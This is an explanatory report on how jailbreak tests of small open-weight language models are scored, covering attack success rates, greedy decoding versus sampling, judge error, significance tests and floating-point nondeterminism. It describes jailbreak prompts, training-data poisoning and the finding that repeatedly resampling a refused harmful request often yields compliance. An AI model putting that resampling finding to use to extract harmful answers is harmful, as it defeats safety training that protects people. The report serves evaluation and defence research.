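# Greedy decoding and the release of transcripts in jailbreak tests of small language models

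## How a jailbreak test on a small model produces a score

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or malware. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request its safety training should make it refuse. To measure how vulnerable a model is to jailbreaks, researchers send it harmful requests, usually reworded or wrapped in text that proved effective in earlier work. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of these requests that get a harmful answer.

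Researchers do much of their jailbreak testing on small open-weight models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusted, also called weights) and run the model. "Small" here means roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters, few enough to run on one graphics card. Many researchers who test such models use greedy decoding, which removes chance from the model's choice of words, so that others can repeat the test. Some also publish full transcripts, with every system prompt, user prompt and answer. Both practices have critics, and much of the argument depends on how a test produces its score.

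### One request, from the list to the model

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, described a test that is convenient to follow because they fixed nearly every setting. They drew up 100 harmful requests, ten in each of ten categories modelled on OpenAI's usage policies. They paired each with a harmless request on the same topic, to catch models that refuse too much. Take one request from the fraud category. A tester can send it as it stands, which gives a baseline, or put it inside a jailbreak prompt. (Chao and colleagues also publish the jailbreak prompts and the answers to them, a choice that a later section weighs.)

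Before the text reaches the model, software places it in a chat template, which marks where the user's turn begins and ends. The template often includes a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before anything the user writes. The choice of template can change the score. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) compared templates with and without the turn markers on Llama models that had gone through extra training on school mathematics, and the models were generally safer with the markers. In JailbreakBench, Llama-2 gets a long system prompt that tells it to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Vicuna, the other open-weight model in the set, gets two sentences about being helpful, detailed and polite. This difference could account for part of any gap between the two models' scores.

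### Choosing the next token

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose that after the fraud request the model gives 0.44 to a token that would open a refusal, 0.33 to a token that would open a compliant answer, and 0.23 to a token that could lead either way. (A real vocabulary runs to many thousands of tokens; here the rest get zero to keep the sums easy.)

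The decoding rule then turns those probabilities into a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which here is the refusal token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so about 44 in 100 sampled answers would open with the refusal token and the rest would open some other way.

Temperature changes how varied the draws are. The model first gives each token *i* a raw score $z_i$, and the softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities at temperature *T*:

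$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

If the probabilities at temperature 1 are already known, the new ones follow by raising each to the power 1/*T* and rescaling so that they add up to 1. For the three tokens this gives:

| Temperature | Refusal token | Compliant token | Neutral token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | under 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
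| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

Lowering the temperature gives the most likely token a larger share of the probability, and raising it makes the probabilities more even, but the tokens stay in the same order. The formula divides by the temperature, so it can't be used at exactly 0, and software treats "temperature 0" as a request for greedy decoding.

The software then appends the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next position. An early token therefore affects everything after it, so a reply that opens as a refusal tends to continue as one. With the same weights, the same input and exact arithmetic, greedy decoding would return the same text on every run. Computers do not do exact arithmetic, and a later section explains why this matters. Chao and colleagues use greedy decoding for all their models and by default stop each answer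 at 150 tokens.

A tester who doesn't choose decoding settings gets the defaults, which vary by model and by the program running it. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) lists the defaults it used for twelve models. The small Llama models sampled at temperature 0.6 and the small Qwen models at 0.7, both with additional limits that excluded unlikely tokens. Phi-3.5-mini decoded greedily because its configuration file has no sampling settings. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) notes that Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, defaults to a temperature of 0.8. A table of small models on "default settings" may therefore compare sampled answers from one model with greedy answers from another.

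### The judge's label and the average

A judge then labels the model's answer to the fraud request. The judge can be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. Chao and colleagues compared six automated judges against expert labels on 300 examples and chose Llama-3-70B with a custom instruction, which agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time. The simplest judge, which matched phrases, agreed with them 56.0% of the time.

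Researchers must also decide whether an answer that is neither a clean refusal nor full help counts as a success. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) count a refusal followed by some unsafe help as a successful jailbreak, and silence as a refusal. Another team could use different rules and get a different score from the same answers.

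Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a compact notation for the whole procedure. A system *L* with configuration $\phi$ (system prompt, temperature, decoding rule, answer length and so on) turns a prompt *P* into a response $R = L(P;\phi)$, and a judge *J* maps the response and the prompt to 1 for success or 0 for failure. With one answer to each of *n* requests, the score is the average of those labels:

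$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i)$$

Some studies allow many attempts per request and count the request as broken if any attempt succeeds. They also call the result an ASR, but it is a different quantity that grows with the number of attempts.

JailbreakBench has 100 prompts, so each label changes the score by one percentage point. One hand-written jailbreak template scored 90% there on Vicuna-13B and 0% on Llama-2-7B, and changing a few labels would not close that gap. Smaller gaps need more care because the prompts are only a sample of the requests someone might make. Pal puts the 95% margin at up to 5 points either way for 400 prompts when the attack success rate (ASR) is near 50%, and the same calculation gives about 10 points for 100 prompts. Greedy decoding does not reduce this margin, which comes from the choice of prompts.

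An ASR also needs a baseline, since a model may answer some harmful requests without any jailbreak. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent eight open-weight models 264 requests, first plain and then inside jailbreak prompts. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. They call the difference of 7.57 percentage points the "resilience gap", and it is a better measure of what the jailbreak prompts added than the 18.65% alone.

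### Why testers use small open-weight models

Cost is the obvious reason to test small models, since a student can run them for free. Pal ran every model below 8 billion parameters on a free graphics card in Google Colab, an online notebook service, after compressing each weight to 4 bits.

Control over the model matters at least as much for a test that others should be able to repeat. Someone who runs a model locally can choose and record the template, decoding rule and software version, and nobody else can alter their copy of the weights. A company can change a model it hosts. Chao and colleagues report that after they released their prompts, one attack's success rate on OpenAI's GPT models dropped to about 5%, probably because of safety patches. Maple and colleagues add that open weights let them control who retains the test prompts and avoid terms of service that may forbid adversarial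 testing.

Open weights bring these benefits in full only to people who run the model themselves. Maple and colleagues used their models through a hosting company, Together AI, and lost two of the ten they had selected when the company changed its catalogue soon after.

Testing small models is also worthwhile in itself. Jaiswal and colleagues chose models of 1 to 7 billion parameters because these run on edge devices and on local graphics cards in universities and small companies, where their owners cannot afford to retrain them for safety. Once someone has downloaded such a model, no central operator monitors its use or patches its weaknesses. A high ASR on a 3-billion-parameter model is therefore a problem for the people who deploy it, whatever it implies about larger models.

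### What small-model scores leave open about larger models

A small model's score may not imply much about larger models. Within the Qwen2.5 family, Pal found that the attack success rate under published jailbreak templates fell from 70.8% at 0.5 billion parameters to 51.2% at 7 billion and 12.6% at 72 billion. In the Llama models it fell from 65.6% at 1 billion to 17.4% at 70 billion. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) shows a similar decline among much smaller models, with mean vulnerability at 0.784 for 150 million parameters, 0.703 for 300 million and 0.491 for 1 billion. In the MLCommons test, the three models of 31 billion parameters or fewer had an average resilience gap of about 21 points, while three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues call the size difference preliminary, which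 seems right for a test of eight models.

Other results do not fit the slope. Pal notes that HarmBench, an earlier benchmark, showed no link between size and robustness inside model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and that in one set of distilled models an attack worked *better* on the larger ones. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested seven models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and found a correlation of −0.64 between size and ASR, with a p-value of 0.12. The paper concludes that size does not predict robustness. Seven models are too few to support that conclusion, because the correlation is fairly strong and the test could easily have missed a real effect.

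Pal's steep curves may not reflect size alone, because the small models ran locally with compressed weights while the large ones ran on hosted services. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, scored only 25.4%, well below models of similar size, but it is also the only model that Pal lists as decoding greedily. Its advantage may be real, but the comparison can't establish that because the decoding method differed too.

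A large model is not always safer than a small one. Some jailbreaks disguise the request in a code or an unusual format. Maple and colleagues note that a model below some level of ability answers such a prompt harmlessly only because it fails to interpret it, while a more able model can interpret it and may comply. A low score on a small model can therefore hide a weakness that appears only in larger models. Small models also give more unclear replies. In Pal's test, 31.1% of the smallest Qwen model's replies were neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance, compared with 1.4% for the largest. For these reasons, there is no fixed way to convert a score at 3 billion parameters into a score at 300 billion.

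### Repeating, replicating and validity

People who call a jailbreak test "reproducible" may mean either of two things, and neither guarantees that the test measures the right thing.

Repeating a run means getting the same result from the same model, prompts, settings and judge. Niloy and Rahaman sampled one answer per prompt at temperature 0.7 without setting a random seed, the starting number that lets software replay the same random draws. They also did not record which version of Ollama generated the answers. They acknowledge that a rerun may give different responses. Greedy decoding would remove the random draws.

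Replicating a finding means reaching the same conclusion with different prompts, a different model and perhaps a different judge. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the success rates that the inventors of attacks had published. They suggest several causes, including different definitions of success and newer target models. Holding the decoding rule constant would not remove these causes.

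A score is valid if it measures the risk its users think it measures. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate how a score can lack validity with a deliberately silly definition, which counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A test using that definition would be perfectly repeatable but would not measure safety.

Niloy and Rahaman first used a judge that looked for refusal phrases. It scored Llama-3-8B at 16.8% and Llama-3.1-8B at 40.8%. A second judge, a language model that read the content, scored them at 17.2% and 18.4%. The phrase list recognised only straight apostrophes, so the first judge counted at least 49 of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals, which contained curly apostrophes, as successful jailbreaks. It would have made the same mistake every time it was run on the same text. The second judge has not yet been checked against human labels.

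Judge error can distort a score even when the judge is good. Chouldechova and colleagues show that if $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of truly harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The JailbreakBench judge had a TPR of 94.5% and an FPR of 11.6% on its validation set. If those rates carried over to a model with a true success rate of 10%, the test would report about 20%.

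The choice of attack also raises a validity problem, because many jailbreak methods have adjustable settings and a study often reports only one. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), by Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, compared the success rate of the best single setting with the share of requests that at least one tested setting could break. Across two attack families and three models, that share was 18 to 33 percentage points higher. Treating the single-setting score as the model's exposure to that kind of attack would have underestimated the exposure by that much, even if every run gave identical results when repeated.

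## The case for greedy decoding

Most jailbreak tests compare one model with another, or one model with and without a defence. Researchers who use greedy decoding argue that it gives each prompt exactly one answer, so a difference between two scores can't come from random sampling, and one run per prompt is enough. *AgentSecBench* (2026) gives this reason in a test of two very small Qwen models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters). The test pairs each attack with a harmless control and runs both under six defences. With greedy decoding, any gap within a pair must come from the attack text or the defence.

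Pal ran twelve models on different default settings but recommends using one decoding rule for every model, such as greedy decoding with up to 512 new tokens, as in HarmBench.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) gives another reason for greedy decoding. Its task has one correct answer, so sampling would add variance but no information. That reason applies less well to jailbreak tests, which are partly meant to measure how often a model complies with a request.

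### What the random draw adds to a score

Take a test of 100 prompts. Under sampling, the model's behaviour is certain on 80 of them: it always refuses or always complies. On the other 20 it has a 50% chance of giving a harmful answer. Each uncertain prompt adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the variance of the number of harmful answers, so the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{20 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = \sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$$

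The ASR therefore varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The difference between two such models has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2 points, because the variances add. Two equally vulnerable models would differ by 7 points or more by chance in about one comparison in 25.

Greedy decoding removes this part of the noise. The model gives the same answer every time to each of the 20 uncertain prompts, at least if the arithmetic is exact.

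The benefit is easier to see prompt by prompt. If a tester samples from the same model twice, each uncertain prompt has an even chance of getting different labels, so about 10 of the 100 labels will change. Now suppose the tester adds a defence between the runs and again finds 10 changed labels. Under sampling, the tester would expect about that many changes even if the defence had no effect. Under ideal greedy decoding, all 10 changes come from the defence, and the tester can read those 10 pairs of answers to find out what it did.

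Greedy decoding also takes little compute. Averaging five sampled answers per prompt would reduce the 2.2 points to 1.0 but take five times as much compute, which matters to a student with a free graphics card.

### The thermostat objection

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!" The objection starts by splitting the variance of a score in two. Let $x$ be a model's expected score on a prompt, $\sigma^2$ the variance that comes from sampling an answer to that prompt, and *n* the number of prompts. Then the variance of the average score is

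$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{n}$$

The variance of a test's average score has two parts, one from which prompts happen to be in the test and one from the random sampling of responses. Greedy decoding removes the second part but can increase the first, because it replaces each prompt's expected score with 0 or 1.

Miller works through a test of true-or-false questions in which the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under sampling, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance from sampling the answers is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. Greedy decoding turns every probability above one half into 1 and every other into 0, which removes the sampling variance but raises the variance between questions to 1/4. In this example, one greedy run therefore has the same total variance as one sampled run. The score no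 longer changes when the tester reruns the test, but it would change if the tester changed the questions. Averaging many sampled answers to each question would have brought the total down towards 1/12.

The rounding can also move the score itself. If the probabilities in Miller's example run from 1/3 to 1 instead, the expected score is 2/3 under sampling and 3/4 under greedy decoding. In the 100-prompt test above, the 20 uncertain prompts contribute 10 harmful answers on average under sampling. Under greedy decoding they could contribute anything from none to 20. If the model leans very slightly towards refusal on all of them, the ASR comes out 10 points lower, and it does so on every run. (Miller's examples use one-token answers. A jailbreak answer runs to hundreds of tokens, and taking the likeliest token at each step need not lead to the likelier label, so the effect on a real test is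 harder to predict.)

Some evidence supports the trade-off that Miller describes. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separated the two kinds of noise on CRUXEval, a coding benchmark. At temperature 0.8, most of the noise in comparisons between models came from sampling answers, and at 0.2 most came from the choice of questions. Total noise was about the same at both temperatures. Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, so it is unclear whether refusals follow the same pattern.

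However, switching to greedy decoding sometimes makes little difference to the scores. *PoisonForge* (2026) measured how often models with poisoned training data showed the behaviour that the attacker had planted. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the average success rate was 38.4% with greedy decoding and 38.9% at temperature 0.7. Individual configurations moved by 1.8 points on average, and their ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.991). This supports using greedy decoding when the aim is only to rank attacks or defences. The result may not carry over to jailbreak prompts, though, because a behaviour planted in training may be more clear-cut than a refusal on a borderline request.

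### What one perfect run still can't settle

Suppose two models, A and B, answer the same 100 prompts with greedy decoding. Both give harmful answers to 20 prompts, only A does on another 11, and only B does on another 3. A's attack success rate (ASR) is therefore 31% and B's is 23%. Every rerun gives the same two numbers. The tester presumably wants to know whether A would also do worse on other prompts of the same kind.

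McNemar's test addresses this for paired yes-or-no results. It ignores the prompts on which the models agree and looks only at the discordant ones, here 14. If the models are equally vulnerable, each discordant prompt is as likely to count against A as against B, so the 14 prompts behave like 14 tosses of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3, in either direction, is

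$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{14}{0}+\binom{14}{1}+\binom{14}{2}+\binom{14}{3}}{2^{14}} = \frac{2 \times 470}{16384} \approx 0.057$$

If the two models were equally vulnerable, a gap this large would appear in about one test in 17. That is weak evidence that A is more vulnerable, and rerunning the same prompts would not strengthen it.

Pairing the prompts does help. Treating 31% and 23% as results from unrelated sets of prompts would give a *p* of about 0.20. Both Miller and Wang recommend paired comparisons because models tend to do badly on the same questions, and pairing cancels out that shared difficulty without requiring more data. Pairing also helps with sampled answers, but using a single sampled answer per prompt would add prompts that are discordant only by chance and make the comparison less precise.

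The choice of formula matters with so few discordant prompts. For the same data, Miller's paired standard error, which relies on a normal approximation, gives a *p* of about 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05, while the exact test gives a *p* above it. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such approximations are fine for benchmarks of thousands of examples but unreliable for small ones. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (2026) switches to the exact version of McNemar's test whenever there are fewer than 25 discordant pairs, which would cover this example.

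The exact test also needs at least six discordant prompts to reach *p* < 0.05. Five that all go the same way give *p* = 0.0625, and six give 0.031. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports results on both sides of this threshold, from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters given 100 harmful requests written in look-alike characters. Llama-3.1-8B refused more often than Qwen2.5-7B, with all seven discordant prompts in that direction (*p* = 0.016). Across the training stages of another model, refusals fell from 99 to 94, with five discordant prompts (*p* = 0.06). *AgentSecBench* uses eight attack cases per task, so a defence would have to change at least six of them in the same direction to reach that threshold.

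Large effects easily reach statistical significance. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guardrails with 100 prompts per comparison, a fall in ASR from 42% to 17% gave a *p* of about 0.00001. Small effects need many more prompts. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026), which tested whether a technique for speeding up models alters their safety behaviour, reports that the smallest differences it could detect were about 7.4 to 8.3 points in individual comparisons and about 4.3 points in the pooled data. Most papers that use greedy decoding could report their own detection limits without any drawback.

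A stronger version of the one-run argument rejects error bars altogether. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) tested whether text that a language agent had supposedly discarded still influenced its output through cached memory, and found that it did in all 63 combinations of model and setting. The paper calls this an exact census and gives no confidence intervals, on the grounds that deterministic outputs have no sampling distribution. This is correct for those 63 cases, and a result of 63 out of 63 hardly needs an error bar, but the reasoning doesn't carry over to an ASR. Wang gives the counterexample of two deterministic models that get 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions right. With a different 100 questions, each score would vary with a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the second model isn't reliably better. This noise can be ignored only if the questions in the test are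 the only ones of interest.

The experiments in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) use greedy decoding on Llama-3.1-8B, and the paper counts a result as replicated only if it holds on fresh items.

### Larsen's test of the one-run claim

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how repeatable greedy refusals are in four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. The test used 876 harmful requests, 491 from the AdvBench collection and 385 from HarmBench, without any jailbreak wrapping. Each model answered every request with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 answers. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

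A prompt flips at a given temperature if its five answers don't all get the same label. At temperature 0 the seed should have no effect, so the five runs are repeats.

| Prompts that flip at temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 16.8% |
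| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 19.4% |

Greedy decoding makes labels more stable, though the gain varies by model. Llama's flip rate is almost four-fifths lower at temperature 0 than at 1.0, while Qwen 3's is only about a third lower. The rates would probably be lower in a test with just two labels. When Larsen pooled all 20 answers per prompt, the average flip rate was 24.9% with three labels, 17.8% when partial compliance counted as compliance, and 11.4% when it counted as refusal.

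The flips are also more common in some kinds of request than others. A request counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. For Llama, 89.3% of the 112 requests about copyrighted text were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests. A test with many copyright requests will therefore look less repeatable than one without them.

Larsen then measured how often a single answer matches the majority of the five answers at the same temperature. This analysis covers only Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. A single answer agreed with the majority for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. Larsen concludes that one answer per prompt is enough under greedy decoding and that higher temperatures require more. These percentages slightly overstate the agreement, because the single answer is one of the five that decide the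 majority.

This is the best direct support for the one-run claim, but the 98.7% measures agreement only with other greedy runs, not with the model's behavior in use, where people may well sample at Llama's default temperature of 0.6. A prompt that the model refuses in all five greedy runs but answers in three of every ten sampled runs would count as perfectly reliable in this analysis. There is no simple correction, because the ASR doesn't always rise with temperature. In Larsen's data, the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, came at temperature 1.0, perhaps because some answers were too incoherent to be useful.

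### Changed text, changed labels and an unsteady judge

The flip rates at temperature 0 are above zero, so greedy decoding is not fully deterministic. Larsen found that Llama gave byte-identical answers in all five greedy runs for 73.4% of prompts, while Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. Larsen points to floating-point arithmetic on the graphics card as the likely cause, which the next section discusses.

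Most differences in wording did not affect the label. Qwen 2.5's text varied on 722 prompts, but its label changed on only 81. So a study can come close to reproducing its score even if it fails to reproduce its transcripts.

The judge caused some of those 81 flips. Among the 154 prompts for which Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers, the judge assigned mixed labels to 9. For Llama this happened on 1 prompt out of 643. The Claude judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed. Larsen treats the 9 as a minimum, because judge noise must also affect prompts whose answers vary. If the judge was equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts, it would account for about 51 of the 81 flips. That is an extrapolation, but it suggests that using greedy decoding for the model and not the judge fixes only part of the problem.

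Larsen also estimated how quickly someone could get a harmful answer by repeating a request. Of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt, 454 produced full compliance at least once in 20 answers. For these, the median expected number of tries was two, and 69% would produce full compliance within five. With independent tries, the expected number is one divided by the compliance rate, so a median of two means that half of these combinations complied in at least half of their answers. The paper nevertheless presents the result as a danger even for prompts that models usually refuse. The other 3,050 combinations never produced full compliance, but 20 answers give little information about harmful answers rarer than about one in 20.

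### How papers justify and report the choice

Many papers justify greedy decoding briefly or not at all. *The Great Pretender* (2026) criticizes most jailbreak papers for neither fixing nor reporting the temperature. It then says that a model at temperature 0 will "always" give the same response, but adds in a footnote that some of the models it tested did not. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026), on training models to refuse, states that all its evaluations use deterministic decoding. It also lists answer limits, judges and hardware, which is more than many papers report, but its statement about decoding doesn't show whether anyone ran the evaluations twice.

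Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *TukaBench* that they query all models with greedy decoding "to support reproducibility". Their benchmark tests jailbreaks in African languages, mostly on large models accessed through hosted services, including GPT-5.2. According to *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 family rejects any temperature setting, and 33 of the 205 models in the paper's catalogue offer no control over temperature. So greedy decoding may not have been available for every model in TukaBench. The providers of two other models, Grok-3 and Grok-4, withdrew them during the study. A tester who runs a small open-weight model locally has neither problem.

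Other papers limit the claim to what they can support. *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of character-level reasoning, claims reproducible outputs only "for a given backend version", where the backend is the software that runs the model. Its planned code release includes a record of each run's graphics card, software version and weight compression. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) reran one set of 80 tasks under a different driver and reproduced every step, but other outputs in its data diverged. It describes each greedy result as a single draw from a decoder whose output depends on more than the prompt. This one-sentence description is more accurate than "deterministic".

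Readers can also use a repeat run to judge how small a difference to take seriously. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reran 700 prompts against jailbreak defences with greedy decoding, and the text of 6.3% of the answers changed. *CounterSteer* (2026), which tests a defence against hostile instructions hidden in documents, found that the success rate against undefended models ranged from 43.2% to 48.9% across greedy runs. The paper reports one designated run per model and never averages runs. Its defence reduced the rate from 47.5% to 7.9% on one model, which is far more than the variation between runs, but that variation could account for a 5-point improvement.

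Readers also need to know whether a score comes from one greedy answer per prompt or from the best of many sampled answers, because Chouldechova and colleagues show that the two kinds of score are not comparable. Nguyen and colleagues advise against relying on single answers at all. Tests that do rely on them can follow the rule in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*. Across separate launches of one experiment, 385 of 388 greedy results agreed, and the paper bases no verdict on a margin smaller than the 0.77% disagreement.

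## When greedy decoding returns different text

Greedy decoding can return different text because computers round their arithmetic, and the rounded result depends on how many requests the software processes together, which graphics card runs the model, and which number format holds the weights. Testers often don't choose or record these conditions. The rounding differences are tiny and usually don't change the text, but occasionally one changes a token. Later tokens depend on that token, so the rest of the answer can change too. This is probably why most of Larsen's Qwen 2.5 answers differed between greedy runs.

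### From a rounding error to a different answer

Language models usually run in 16-bit number formats. A common one, bfloat16, stores 7 binary digits after the leading one. FP16 stores 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 stores 23. With *m* stored digits, neighbouring numbers between $2^k$ and $2^{k+1}$ are $2^{k-m}$ apart. Between 16 and 32, the spacing is 0.125 in bfloat16, about 0.016 in FP16 and about 0.000002 in FP32.

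Suppose a token that opens a refusal has an exact score of 20.06, and one that opens a compliant answer has 20.01. In bfloat16 both scores round to 20.0, so the software picks a token by whatever tie-breaking rule it has. In FP16 the refusal token would stay ahead.

A model computes every score from sums with thousands of terms, and two runs can differ if they add those terms in a different order. The same number always rounds the same way, but the order of addition changes which numbers get rounded. In bfloat16, adding 0.05 to 20 gives 20.05, which rounds back to 20, and adding another 0.05 again leaves 20. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.1, and the total of 20.1 rounds to 20.125. Real programs usually keep running totals in a finer format and round at the end, so the differences start out smaller than in this example.

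Batch size, the number of requests that the software processes together, can change the order in which numbers are added. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines, explains how. Each operation in the model runs as a kernel, a small program that divides the work among the graphics card's cores. A large batch provides enough work for each core to compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial sums, which is faster but changes the order of addition.

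The post demonstrates this by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. The two results should be identical, but they differed by as much as 1,669. The example exaggerates the effect, because the sums contain terms as large as a million that mostly cancel.

A changed score matters only if it puts a different token in first place. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition. Let the leading token have score $z_1$ and a rival $z_2$, and let a change of setup shift the two scores by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. The rival overtakes the leader when

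$$\delta_2 - \delta_1 > z_1 - z_2$$

On TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, switching between bfloat16 and FP16 typically shifted each score by about 0.026, so the left side of the inequality is typically around 0.04. In the fraud example at the start of this report, the two leading tokens had probabilities of 0.44 and 0.33. Their scores therefore differed by ln(0.44/0.33), or about 0.29, and shifts this small would be unlikely to reverse their order. If the probabilities were 0.40 and 0.39, the gap would be 0.025 and the order could easily change.

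The measurements fit this account. On 100 school mathematics problems, TinyLlama gave different answers in bfloat16 and FP16 on 59. In 30 of those 59, the top two tokens were exactly tied in bfloat16 where the answers first differed. Where the answers agreed, the median gap between the top two tokens was about 5.9.

A token can lead by several percentage points and still be only one rounding step ahead. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the most probable tokens at a point where two bfloat16 runs diverged. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The first pair corresponds to a score gap of almost exactly 0.125, which is one bfloat16 step for scores between 16 and 32, and the second pair corresponds to a tie.

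Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities on four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters while varying the other prompts in the batch. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The softmax formula explains much of this. A small shift $\delta$ in one token's score changes its probability *p* by about $p(1-p)\delta$, which is 0.25$\delta$ at *p* = 0.5 but only 0.01$\delta$ at *p* = 0.99. The size of the variation was similar in all four models, so Fu and colleagues suggest that some models' text varies more because those models more often produce mid-range probabilities or write longer answers.

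Once two runs choose different tokens, the text that follows usually differs too. A different token in the opening words can turn a refusal into an answer, but one that comes after a clear refusal will probably change only the wording.

### Batch size or thread timing

Another common explanation for varying output is thread timing. A graphics card runs thousands of threads in parallel. If each thread adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition changes from run to run. Thinking Machines quotes a version of this explanation from Yuan and colleagues and disputes it.

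The post starts with a test that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics card. All 1,000 results match to the last bit. Timing affects a result only when a kernel lets threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, and the kernels that language models use to generate text normally avoid this. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will therefore return the same answers. But no user controls the whole set. The number of other people using the server determines the batch size, which determines the order of addition, so the result looks random to each user. According to the post, servers running on ordinary processors have the same problem.

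Other researchers' results support the post on this point. Du and colleagues found that repeated runs in a single number format were identical at batch size 1 and at fixed batch sizes up to 32, whether the strict determinism settings in the machine-learning library PyTorch were on or off. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* reran its tests with a second random seed, which should have no effect under greedy decoding, and all 12,018 pairs of outputs matched byte for byte. Its software read usage counters before and after each request, which suggests that requests ran one at a time.

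Yuan and colleagues varied batch size and hardware, not thread timing, so their measurements don't contradict the post either. Thread timing may still matter for unusual kernels, but a tester who wants repeatable text should look at batching first.

To show how much batching can change an answer, Horace He asked Qwen3-235B the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model returned 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The other differences appeared later. This model is about 20 times larger than the largest in this report's range, and the answers are long. Under JailbreakBench's default limit of 150 tokens, the answers would have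 had far fewer tokens in which to diverge.

He then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add the terms of each request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. All 1,000 answers were identical.

Batch-invariant kernels lack some of the optimizations that make ordinary kernels fast. For matrix multiplication, the software uses one configuration for every batch size, which reduces speed by about 20%. For attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones, the software fixes the size of the groups into which it divides earlier positions. An ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 positions into four groups of 250 on one run and into a different number of groups on the next. The batch-invariant kernel always divides them into three groups of 256 and one of 232, so the grouping doesn't depend on how busy the card is.

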